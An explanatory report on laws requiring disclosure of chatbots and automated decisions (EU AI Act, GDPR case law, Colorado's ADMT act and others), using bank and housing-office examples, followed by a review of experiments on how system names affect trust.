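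The duty falls on the provider, whereas Utah and Maine place it on the business that uses the bot. A bank that buys Sam ready-made can therefore expect the supplier to have built in the notice, while a bank that develops Sam itself and runs it under its own name is the provider. Putting the duty on the provider makes sense when the law depends on the kind of system, because the supplier knows what it built. Orrick warns that companies using licensed chatbots may know little about the product's design. In Utah, a supplier's update could add a language model to such a company's bot without the company realising that it now had a duty to answer customers' questions.

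#### What the notice must contain

The European Commission suggests wording such as "You are interacting with an AI system". Under paragraph 38, notices that are not enough on their own include a line in the terms and conditions, a vague label such as "assistant", and a general statement that "Services on this website use AI". Nor is it enough to refer only to the underlying technology, as in "this system uses LLMs", without explaining what the system does, what it means for the user and that it is artificial.

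Paragraph 38 is official guidance that naming the technology is not enough. A bank that wrote only "Sam uses an LLM" would accurately disclose the type of system but still fail to comply, because surveys show that many people don't know what a language model does, and some would not realise from the abbreviation that Sam isn't a person. The European Commission doesn't object to naming the technology in a fuller notice. The bank could write, "You are talking to an AI system. It composes its own answers and can get them wrong."

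In the EU, one notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. An AI system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. Utah, by contrast, mainly requires disclosure when a customer asks.

#### When AI is obvious

Providers don't have to give a notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission wants this exception limited to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It would apply the exception to coding assistants available only to professional developers and to computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, but not to helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for human ones. It also says that people's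 general awareness of chatbots doesn't mean they will recognise one.

Jones and Bergen's Turing tests support that last point more strongly for language models with a human persona than for those without one. Even for a plain bot, the provider would have to show that its likely audience would find it obvious that they were dealing with a bot. The European Commission rules out the exception when that audience may include children, older people or others for whom this is less obvious, so a bank that serves the general public could rarely rely on the exception.

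### A labelled chat and an unlabelled refusal

Suppose a customer asks the language-model Sam about interest rates on a loan and sees the notice that Sam is AI. The customer then applies through a form, a statistical classifier scores the application, and an employee follows the score and refuses the loan. Article 50(1) covers the conversation but not the refusal. The European Commission expressly excludes "backend decision-support systems where the user only sees the AI output" and can't interact with the system directly. The customer may therefore never learn that a model helped to refuse the loan.

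Article 26(11) requires a separate notice for high-risk systems, which is meant to cover the refusal. The European Commission calls the two duties complementary and lets providers and deployers combine them in one notice. But the article doesn't apply until December 2027, and it may never apply to a private lender's older model. For now, the AI Act requires a notice for the part of the process that matters less to the customer. Other laws on automated decisions may require the bank to say more.

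Labelling the chat could make the unlabelled letter misleading. A customer who has seen the bank label its chat "AI" might assume that a person was responsible for anything without a label. That would be a reasonable inference, though nobody appears to have tested whether customers make it.

Some cases fall between conversation and decision. If Sam tells the customer that the bank has refused the loan, the notice covers that message, but it doesn't reveal whether Sam made the decision or only passed it on. An online form that returns an instant refusal is harder to classify. The European Commission accepts that a single input followed by a single reply can be an interaction, but requires a "genuine conversational or responsive character". A bank would probably argue that a form has no such character, and that the customer only sees the output of a background system.

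The state laws also fail to cover refusal letters. Maine's applies when software engages with a consumer in a way that could pass for human, and Utah's applies when generative AI simulates a conversation.

### Is it right to leave scripts out?

The usual reason for a bot notice is that people might mistake the bot for a person. Scripts seem less likely to cause that mistake, and nobody makes it with an out-of-office email. Requiring a notice on every such message would add to what the European Commission calls "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them. Customers might then overlook the notice on a language model that could pass for an employee.

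This is a good argument for exempting out-of-office emails, but a weaker one for exempting every script. In the Turing tests, ELIZA passed as human about as often as GPT-4o did when it wasn't given a persona. A law would therefore be wrong to cover GPT-4o because it might pass for a person but exclude ELIZA because it supposedly wouldn't. Maine's test of whether a reasonable consumer might be misled fits the actual risk better. It would exempt the email but cover a scripted bot named Sam that is shown with a human face.

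The European Commission also justifies the duty under Article 50(1) as a way to help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and match their trust to its reliability. These reasons distinguish scripts from generative models to some extent. Somebody at the bank wrote each of the scripted Sam's replies and could check them, while the language model may invent a fee, so a customer has more cause to double-check the language model. But a script can also be wrong, for example by giving everyone who asks the same outdated interest rate. A notice that says only "AI" doesn't tell the customer which of these problems to expect.

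One argument for including scripts is that customers can't see what kind of system they are dealing with. If the chat window shows no notice, someone who knows the EU rule can't conclude that Sam is a person, because Sam might be a script that can lawfully run without one. Someone who only half knows the rule may wrongly assume that Sam is a person. Leaving scripts out also makes a law harder to enforce. An official in Maine can judge from the chat window and a transcript whether Sam might mislead a reasonable consumer, but an official in Utah must also find out how Sam composed its replies, which the bank itself may not know.

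The distinction is even harder to apply to a bot that switches between scripted and generated replies. Suppose Sam uses the script for common questions and the language model for everything else, and a customer in Utah asks "Are you human?" while Sam is following the script. The bank could argue that it isn't yet using generative AI with this customer. The customer could reply that Sam is one system and the law applies to all of it. Utah's text doesn't settle the point. A law that required every bot that might pass for human to disclose that it isn't would avoid the question.

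If the duty were extended to scripts, a required notice saying "You are interacting with an AI system" would be false or misleading for a simple script, and might make customers doubt answers that the bank's staff had carefully checked. Maine avoids this by requiring the business to say only that the customer isn't dealing with a human being, which is true of both versions of Sam. A warning that the bot composes its own answers and may get them wrong could then apply only to the language model.

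## What must people be told under laws that cover every kind of automated decision?

Maine's wording covers both versions of Sam because it depends on what the customer might believe, regardless of which software writes the replies. Similarly, several laws on automated decisions apply based on how seriously a decision affects someone and how far software made it, so a script can trigger the same duties as a language model. The best-known example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

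### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

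Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to inform people. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. Under all three, the organisation must disclose that it makes decisions of this kind, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person. The housing office would put a general statement on its application form, and a refused tenant could then ask under Article 15 what happened to their own data.

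None of these articles mentions rules, models or learning. The important word is "solely", and an obvious way for organisations to get round it is to have an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, December 2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

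The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If it had ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

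By the same reasoning, a supplier that scores housing claims would owe applicants an explanation if caseworkers refused nearly everyone who scored above 0.60. The case was about a probability, but the reasoning should also apply to a script whose recommendations staff always follow. The Court didn't say how heavily staff must rely on a system's output before Article 22 applies. If caseworkers regularly read the file and overturned a third of the recommendations, the housing office could reasonably argue that it didn't.

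### Would a proper explanation reveal the kind of system?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that they couldn't afford it. The Court held that Article 15 entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

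If the company wants to refuse because of trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The judgment doesn't require anyone to name the kind of system, but a full answer would often reveal it. If the housing office used the script, it could write: "We add up everything you received in March and refuse the claim if the total is above 1,500." Any reader would recognise this as a fixed rule. If the office used the classifier, it could explain that the system compares claims with past ones, and that a rise in income and a recent move together put this claim above the cutoff. The applicant might not know the word "classifier", but would understand that the claim was refused because it resembled other people's claims.

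The language model is harder to explain, because the reason it generates may not describe the principle, if any, that it applied to the back payment. The office could instead report what happens when it runs the file repeatedly, with and without the 600. To do so honestly, it would have to disclose that the unchanged file got the opposite recommendation in three runs out of ten, and few readers would then think a fixed rule had refused them.

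The Court's own suggestion, on the other hand, could leave the applicant unaware of what kind of system refused the claim. "Without the extra 600 in March, your claim would have succeeded" is true of the script, since 1,480 is below the limit. It is also true of the classifier, whose score would have fallen to 0.43, and probably true of the language model. If a court accepted that sentence as sufficient, the applicant would learn what to dispute but not whether the refusal came from a rule, a resemblance to other cases or an unlucky run of the language model.

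In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also allow an organisation to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. The Commission put its amendments to the AI Act in a separate bill, which has become law.

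### Colorado replaces an AI law with a law on computation

Colorado has tried both approaches. Its 2024 law, which never took effect, covered high-risk AI systems and, much like the EU's AI Act, defined AI by whether a system infers how to generate its outputs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

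*Senate Bill 26-189*, the Colorado General Assembly's new law, covers automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. It defines ADMT as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, score, recommendation, classification, ranking or other information. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

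A script fits this definition easily. It takes in an applicant's income, computes a total and refuses the claim. The housing office would have trouble finding an exclusion that helped. The act leaves out 14 technologies, including calculators and databases, but a program that decides a claim does more than a calculator. The act also excludes narrow procedural tasks, though only if they neither produce an inference about someone nor materially influence the decision. (A city office might argue that it isn't "doing business in Colorado", as the act requires of deployers. A contractor running the scheme would find that harder to argue.)

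Under the act, the technique matters only for spreadsheets. The act excludes a spreadsheet only if a person has to analyse it and it doesn't rely on machine learning or a large AI model, such as a language model. If a caseworker adds up incomes in a spreadsheet and considers the total, the act doesn't apply. If a formula returns "refuse" and nobody analyses it, the spreadsheet isn't excluded. If someone copies a fitted model's weights into the cells, the spreadsheet only multiplies and adds, but a learning procedure chose the numbers. The act doesn't specify whether that counts as using machine learning.

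The act excludes activities relating to technologies "used for fraud prevention", followed by a list that ends with controls required by state or federal law. It is unclear whether that legal requirement limits the whole exclusion or only the end of the list. If it limits only the end, the housing office could say that its classifier exists to catch suspect claims, and owe the applicant nothing under the act. The act would still cover the script, whereas the AI Act leaves out the script and probably covers the classifier.

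#### What the applicant learns

Before the office uses the system, it must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it uses covered ADMT and explain how to find out more. A public notice or a link near the application form is enough. If the office then refuses the claim, it has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to ask for more information and what rights the applicant has.

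An applicant who asks for more can learn the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data that went into it. The act does not require disclosure of whether the system was a script, a classifier or a language model, though the name might help an applicant work this out. If the office uses a well-known chatbot, most people will know from the name what kind of system it is, but "ClaimCheck 4.2" means nothing to a tenant. A legal-aid adviser who has seen the same name in other refusals could make more use of it.

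A developer must tell the office what categories of data went into training the system, as far as the developer knows, and notify it of known limitations and material updates. So a supplier that adds a language model to its verification tool would have to notify the office if the update is likely to affect the results. The act does not require the office to pass this information on to applicants.

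A refused applicant can also ask for instructions on correcting wrong personal data, but this right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. The tenant whose building the city renumbered could have the "recent move" corrected, but couldn't demand a change to the score itself. The applicant can also request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must look at the available primary evidence rather than default to the system's output.

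#### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August 2026. It contained seven sample letters, which all open with the words "An automated system was" and do not name the kind of system.

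One sample clearly involves a fixed rule. An organisation that gives grants to home buyers refuses an applicant whose income is above its $75,000 limit. The draft treated the software that checks income as covered ADMT, even though an employee reviews the result, and the letter would have described income above the limit as "an automatic denial factor". In another example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because of a risk score, and the letter had to disclose the score of 82 out of 100, what it predicts, and the rental history and credit score it was based on.

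The August draft therefore came close to type disclosure without using technical names such as "statistical classifier". Applicants who read about an automatic denial factor would know that one fact was decisive, while those who read about a score of 82 would know that the software made a prediction. For the housing office's claimants, that is probably the most useful part of knowing the kind of system.

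The draft had no matching phrase for a generative model. Under its rules, though, a deployer breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the main reasons why the system influenced the decision. Read strictly, this might have prevented the housing office from using its language model at all, since the office can't vouch for the generated reasons. The draft distinguished more clearly between kinds of system in its rules on chatbots, which come from a separate act. Those rules included menu-based and rule-based bots among the bots that may be exempt because they stick to a narrow topic.

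In October the attorney general's office published a revised draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that scripts such as threshold checks and "if-then" cutoff rules should not count as covered automated decision-making technology because they "exercise no discretion of their own". The Chamber also objected that the draft still required deployers to give people their final score or ranking on request, which might let people work out how a model operates.

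The point about discretion is true of the tool, but the decision can still depend on discretion that people exercised earlier. Robodebt's averaging rule had no discretion, but people had already chosen to spread a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights, and a person who received a debt notice had good reason to want to know about that choice. The argument works better for a rule that leaves nothing to choose, such as a legal minimum age, which is roughly where Canada draws its line.

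The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes a presumption from the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If a system produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about someone, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the law presumes that this output materially influenced the decision. A hiring manager who interviews every candidate and also glances at an AI score falls under the presumption. To rebut it, the employer needs evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. An office whose script refuses claims by itself could not rebut the presumption this way, because there is no independent review.

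#### The court challenge

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. On 27 April, the attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The legislature then replaced the law, but the case continued. In early December, Staney wrote that the adopted rules were not yet final, and that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge issues a decision.

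Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. Individuals get no new right to sue. If the judge hasn't ruled by 1 January, Coloradans will have a right to these notices, but nobody will be able to enforce it for the time being.

### How other laws compare

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, compares the two. California's regulations apply only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They are narrower in scope than Colorado's act but require more information up front, including the type of output and how the business uses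 it. Businesses must also offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions.

| Law | Does it cover a script? | What people learn | Must the organisation name the kind of system? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's ADMT regulations | Yes, if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use: the data, the type of output and the human role. On request: how the system processed their data and the result | No | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
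| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, unless it merely applies a clear legal criterion | Notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards | No | In force for federal bodies |
| Australia's Privacy Act, as amended in 2024 | Yes, as a "computer program" | In the privacy policy: which kinds of decisions programs make or help to make, and with what kinds of data | No | From 10 December 2026 |
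| France's rules on administrative algorithms | Yes | In the decision: that an algorithm was involved. On request: the data, parameters and weights applied to them | No, though the answer usually reveals it | In force for public bodies |
| UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, if no human is meaningfully involved | Information about the decision, with ways to respond, get human intervention and contest it | No | In force since February 2026 |
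| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | Why a platform restricted their content or account, and what use it made of automated means | No | In force since February 2024 |
| US credit-denial notices | Yes, because they apply to any refusal | The main reasons, or how to obtain them | No, nor even that the decision was automated | In force; regulators have withdrawn much other guidance |

France comes closest to requiring public bodies to reveal how a system works. A refused claimant can ask for the parameters and any weights, as applied to their own case. The housing office could answer for its classifier by listing a starting score of minus 1.0, 0.8 for the income jump and 0.7 for the recent move. It could answer for the script by quoting the rule. For a language model with billions of weights, an answer that met the legal requirement literally would mean nothing to the claimant.

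Australia's new duty gives individuals the least information. According to the explanatory memorandum to the amending law, "computer program" includes software with pre-programmed rules as well as machine learning, so a scheme like Robodebt would be covered. But a department could comply by stating in its online privacy policy that a program uses tax and benefit records to help raise debts. The duty wouldn't require the department to individually notify a student accused of owing money, or to mention averaging in the policy.

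The UK used to have a version of the GDPR's Article 22. The 2025 act narrowed the restrictions to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data, and allows other fully automated decisions with safeguards. It defines fully automated decisions as those with no meaningful human involvement. That wording is slightly clearer than "solely" about whether a decision counts as automated when an employee only clicks "approve".

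Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that suspends an account to give the user a statement of reasons, including any use of automated means. The platform can use the same standard sentence whether it relied on a list of banned words, a classifier or a language model. The user then learns that software found or judged the post, but not whether it matched a banned word or misclassified a joke.

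#### Reasons without any mention of automation

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down has to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A separate law requires the lender to disclose the applicant's credit score if it relied on one from a credit agency. These duties are the same whether a bank manager, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, and the refusal letter doesn't have to mention software.

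The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that being unable to work out why a model refused someone is no excuse. The bureau has since retreated from guidance in general and withdrew 67 documents in May 2025. The lender's duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. The guidance mostly affects how certain lenders can be about how closely the bureau will check their compliance.

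A good credit-denial notice is more useful for fixing a problem than the notices in Colorado's sample letters, but less useful for understanding it. An applicant who is given "length of employment" as a reason learns what counted against them, but not whether the bank has a minimum of two years or a model that weighs employment against 40 other facts. Waiting six months might guarantee a different answer on that point if the bank has a minimum, but might change nothing if it uses a model.

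### The boundary moves to the human role

Most laws that cover every technique limit their scope by how much a human is involved in the decision. Suppose a caseworker sees the classifier's score on every claim, spends ten minutes on the file and disagrees with the score one time in five. California's regulations probably don't cover the system, because the caseworker actually reviews each file and can overrule the score. Under the GDPR, the office could argue that its decisions aren't solely automated, though it would have to explain why the SCHUFA ruling doesn't apply. Colorado's law presumes that the score mattered unless the office proves otherwise.

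An organisation can manipulate this line as well. It might describe a hurried click as a review under the GDPR, just as it might describe a fitted model as a simple rule under the AI Act. It is hard to say which misdescription is easier to detect. Records can show where a rule came from, while someone investigating a human review has to reconstruct what the reviewer was thinking, or at least how long they spent. Colorado's presumption deals with this by making the organisation produce the evidence. Staney's list of that evidence includes proof that the organisation has sometimes decided against the system's output.

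Crenshaw objects that this penalises accuracy. The October draft presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if its output was consistent with the outcome, so a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time. The objection is partly fair, since agreement alone can't show whether the tool influenced the reviewer. But the presumption only requires the organisation to send notices and offer a review, unless it can show what the reviewer did. The opposite mistake seems worse for a person refused housing, who would not be told about a score that decided the outcome.

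### Do broad definitions cover too much?

The legal scholar Rashida Richardson argues for a broad definition in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022). Her proposed definition for government covers any tool, model or formula that uses computation to automate, aid or replace official decisions. She bases it on how systems affect people's opportunities, rights and safety, because a technical definition lets agencies and vendors argue that a harmful system falls outside it. Disputes over scope have already arisen in New York City, where members of a task force on automated decision systems, set up in 2018, spent much of their time disagreeing over which systems counted.

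Under a broad definition, the housing office's tenants keep their rights if it replaces the classifier with the equivalent one-line script, and nobody has to investigate where the script came from. The hybrid system also remains covered, whichever component determined the decision. A broad definition also protects people when an office doesn't know what kind of system it bought.

Business groups reply that such definitions include far too much ordinary software. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) told Colorado that the state's threshold was much lower than California's and could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the Chamber's concerns about the first draft. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups objected to conflicts with existing laws and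 the short time to prepare. Consumer and privacy groups wanted stronger rules, according to EPIC, one of the groups involved.

Lawmakers have had trouble deciding when these laws should cover spreadsheets, the usual example. An early draft of California's regulations excluded a manager who used a spreadsheet to tally evaluation scores that people had typed in, but covered a company that ran a regression in a spreadsheet to find out what its best managers had in common and then promoted junior staff who resembled them. Coverage therefore depended on what the spreadsheet did in the decision, which seems right. Colorado gets a similar result by requiring human analysis, but it also adds a test based on technique, which its main definition does not include.

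Careful exclusions can mostly meet the objection about spreadsheets, but the worry about diluted notices is harder to answer. Suppose the housing office refuses 10,000 claims a year, 9,500 because a script found income above the legal limit and 500 because the classifier flagged a sound-looking claim as suspect. Under a law that covers only learned models, just those 500 people get a notice, and each learns something unusual about their case. Under a law that covers everything, all 10,000 letters contain the sentence "An automated system was used". Unless the letter explains further, a tenant among the 500 can't tell that the refusal was based on a prediction rather than on income above the limit.

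Narrowing the definition would make the notice meaningful again for those 500 people, but the other 9,500 would no longer get one, and some of them may have lost their allowance because a programmer handled back payments incorrectly. The office could also keep all 10,000 notices and vary the sentence, as in Colorado's August draft, where one letter named an income limit and another a risk score.

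## Does the name given to a system change how far people trust it?

A letter that discloses the kind of system has to name it, and more than one name can be accurate. The housing office could call its classifier a statistical model, an algorithm, a computer program or, under the more likely reading of EU law, an AI system. If applicants trust the classifier more under one name than another, the office can influence how they respond to a refusal without changing how it decides.

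### Ten names and two jobs

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effect of names in two online experiments, mostly with people in the UK. In the first, 397 participants each saw one of ten names that researchers had used for decision-making software. Without being told what the software did, they rated statements about it from 1 to 5.

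"Robot" (3.82), "machine learning" (3.79) and "artificial intelligence" (3.76) scored highest for complexity. "Automated system" (3.19), "decision support system" (3.24) and "computer" (3.25) scored lowest, about half a point below "artificial intelligence". "Computer program", probably the closest of the ten names to a rule-based script, scored 3.51, not significantly different from "artificial intelligence". The name explained 11% of the variation in complexity ratings and 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed.

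Participants also rated how capable each system was. "Sophisticated statistical model" came last at 3.44, compared with 4.01 for "artificial intelligence" and 4.23 for "computer". Yet in the second experiment, people preferred being judged by a statistical model to being judged by an AI for one of the two jobs it covered.

That experiment reused short written scenarios from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, an algorithm assigns a factory worker to check a machine part, using data on how often parts have broken down. In the other, an algorithm evaluates a call-centre worker based on the content and tone of recorded calls. Langer and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with one of six names, or with "a manager", and left the rest of the story almost unchanged. Each of the 622 participants read one version of one scenario, then rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

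| Name in the vignette | Fairness, evaluating staff | Trust, evaluating staff | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
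| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the task was evaluating staff, people rated a system called a "statistical model" 1.05 points higher on fairness and 1.19 points higher on trust than one called "artificial intelligence". These gaps are about 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large. The estimates are rough because only about 40 people read each version, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap in trust runs from 0.6 to 1.7 points. "Algorithm" also scored significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on both measures, but "computer program" and "automated system" did not.

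For assigning work, "statistical model" fell from first to last among the software names, and "computer program" ranked first on both fairness and trust. The names also mattered less, with the best and worst only 0.35 points apart on fairness and 0.68 on trust. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people think harder about what a name implies when they dislike the idea of software doing the job. If so, names would matter most in decisions such as refusing housing, where many people are uneasy about automation.

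The system's task made a bigger difference than its name. Averaged over the six software names, fairness ratings were 2.3 points higher and trust ratings 2.0 points higher when the system assigned work than when it evaluated staff. In the first experiment, participants' views on whether software could outperform a human varied widely between tasks, such as forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, but hardly at all between names. Calling the evaluator a statistical model instead of artificial intelligence narrowed the gap in trust with a human manager by just over half, but participants still trusted the manager much more.

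Several things limit what we can conclude from the statistical model's success. Its full name included the word "sophisticated", and none of the other names included any praise. The names also had no significant effect on a longer set of questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias and whether the worker could appeal. The participants were judging a stranger's case and had nothing at stake. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, so "artificial intelligence" may now bring something quite different to mind.

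The choice of word can change a study's conclusion. Lee found little difference in trust between algorithms and human managers for assigning work. Langer and colleagues' participants trusted a "computer program" about as much as a manager for this job, but trusted an "algorithm", the word Lee used, significantly less. Researchers don't use the word "trust" consistently either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis of 83 studies of AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all.

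Some names for technology have negative associations even when no decision is involved. Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, had 59 Americans rate 25 names for technology on a scale from −4 (bad) to 4 (good). "A bot" was the only name with a negative average, at −0.38, compared with 1.46 for "a software program" and 1.38 for "an automated system". In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 552 people, participants viewed "computers" more favorably than "robots" or "new technologies". A bank that has to label a scripted chat assistant therefore has some reason to avoid the word "bot", even if it is accurate.

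### Do people act on the name?

Langer and colleagues measured opinions, and people don't always act on those. Kausel, Chacón and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured how far people followed advice. They used a standard measure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

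Suppose you predict that a share will cost 100 next month. You then see advice to predict 140, and change your prediction to 110. You have moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.25. If the same advice under another name had moved you to 120, its weight would have been 0.5. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it fully.

Kausel and colleagues found in two studies that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more. This was true both for predicting share prices, which has a right answer, and for judging romantic attraction, which is more subjective. In the first study, 115 participants said whether they preferred advice from a human or from a system with one of several names. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 participants to a name and a task and measured how much weight they gave the advice.

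That preference may be reasonable, because "chatbot" suggests a product made for conversation rather than for forecasting share prices. Neither name would count as disclosing the type of system, since all three types run on algorithms and a chatbot can be either a script or a language model.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students a GPT model's answers to multiple-choice questions and described the adviser as either an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". But neither the label nor the correctness of the advice significantly affected how much the students followed it. They apparently couldn't tell good advice from bad, so a name that made them more trusting would have led them to accept more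 of both.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether following the advice was wise. The person who moved to 120 did better than the one who moved to 110 if the share ends up costing 130, but worse if it ends up at 90. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having participants buy share-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or other participants. People were willing to pay most for the algorithms' forecasts, although these were no better than the others, and they paid more for the advice than they gained from it.

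These experiments asked people to revise an estimate, which is closer to a caseworker's task than to the situation of a tenant who has been refused an allowance. Suppose a housing office's language model recommends refusing a claim and a caseworker makes the final decision. The caseworker may defer to the tool more often if the supplier markets it as an "eligibility algorithm" instead of a "chatbot". The name could then affect the tenant's claim even if the decision letter never mentions it.

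### Fixed rules, learned models and generative models

The most useful experiment for type disclosure would describe the same decision to three groups, telling one that fixed rules made it, another that a classifier fitted to past cases did, and the third that a generative model did. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with people affected by a decision. In Langer and colleagues' experiments, "computer program" can stand in for fixed rules and "sophisticated statistical model" for a classifier, but "artificial intelligence" could mean either a classifier or a generative model.

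Research on "learning" labels comes closest to comparing fixed rules with learned models. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, ran five studies using finance and health care tasks, with 1,167 participants who could earn money for good choices. Participants used an algorithm more when its description included the word "learning".

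However, the label presented the algorithm as becoming more accurate over time, which isn't true of every learned model. The housing office's classifier was trained once on past claims, and its weights stay fixed until someone refits it. A letter could accurately call it a "machine-learning system", but applicants might think that it had been improving ever since and would learn from its mistake in their case. That mistaken belief might lead them to trust it more than they would a script.

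Researchers studying generative models have mostly varied how they present the model instead of comparing it with other kinds of software. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment that found the effect in its title. Messages about language models had mixed effects on how much participants relied on them. A bank that introduces its language model as "Sam, your loan companion" could therefore give customers a different idea of it than a bank that calls it a text generator.

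It is unknown whether people trust a script more than a language model when a letter accurately says which one was used, or whether a short explanation of the name changes their reaction. It is also unknown whether someone refused housing reacts to these names the same way as a volunteer reading about a stranger's job, or whether the name's effect on trust lasts beyond the first letter.

### What happens when organisations disclose AI at all

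There is more research on disclosing that AI or a bot was involved. In the best-known field study, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. The chatbot sold as well as proficient staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. When the same chatbot said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers have since become far more used to chatbots, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to what would happen today.

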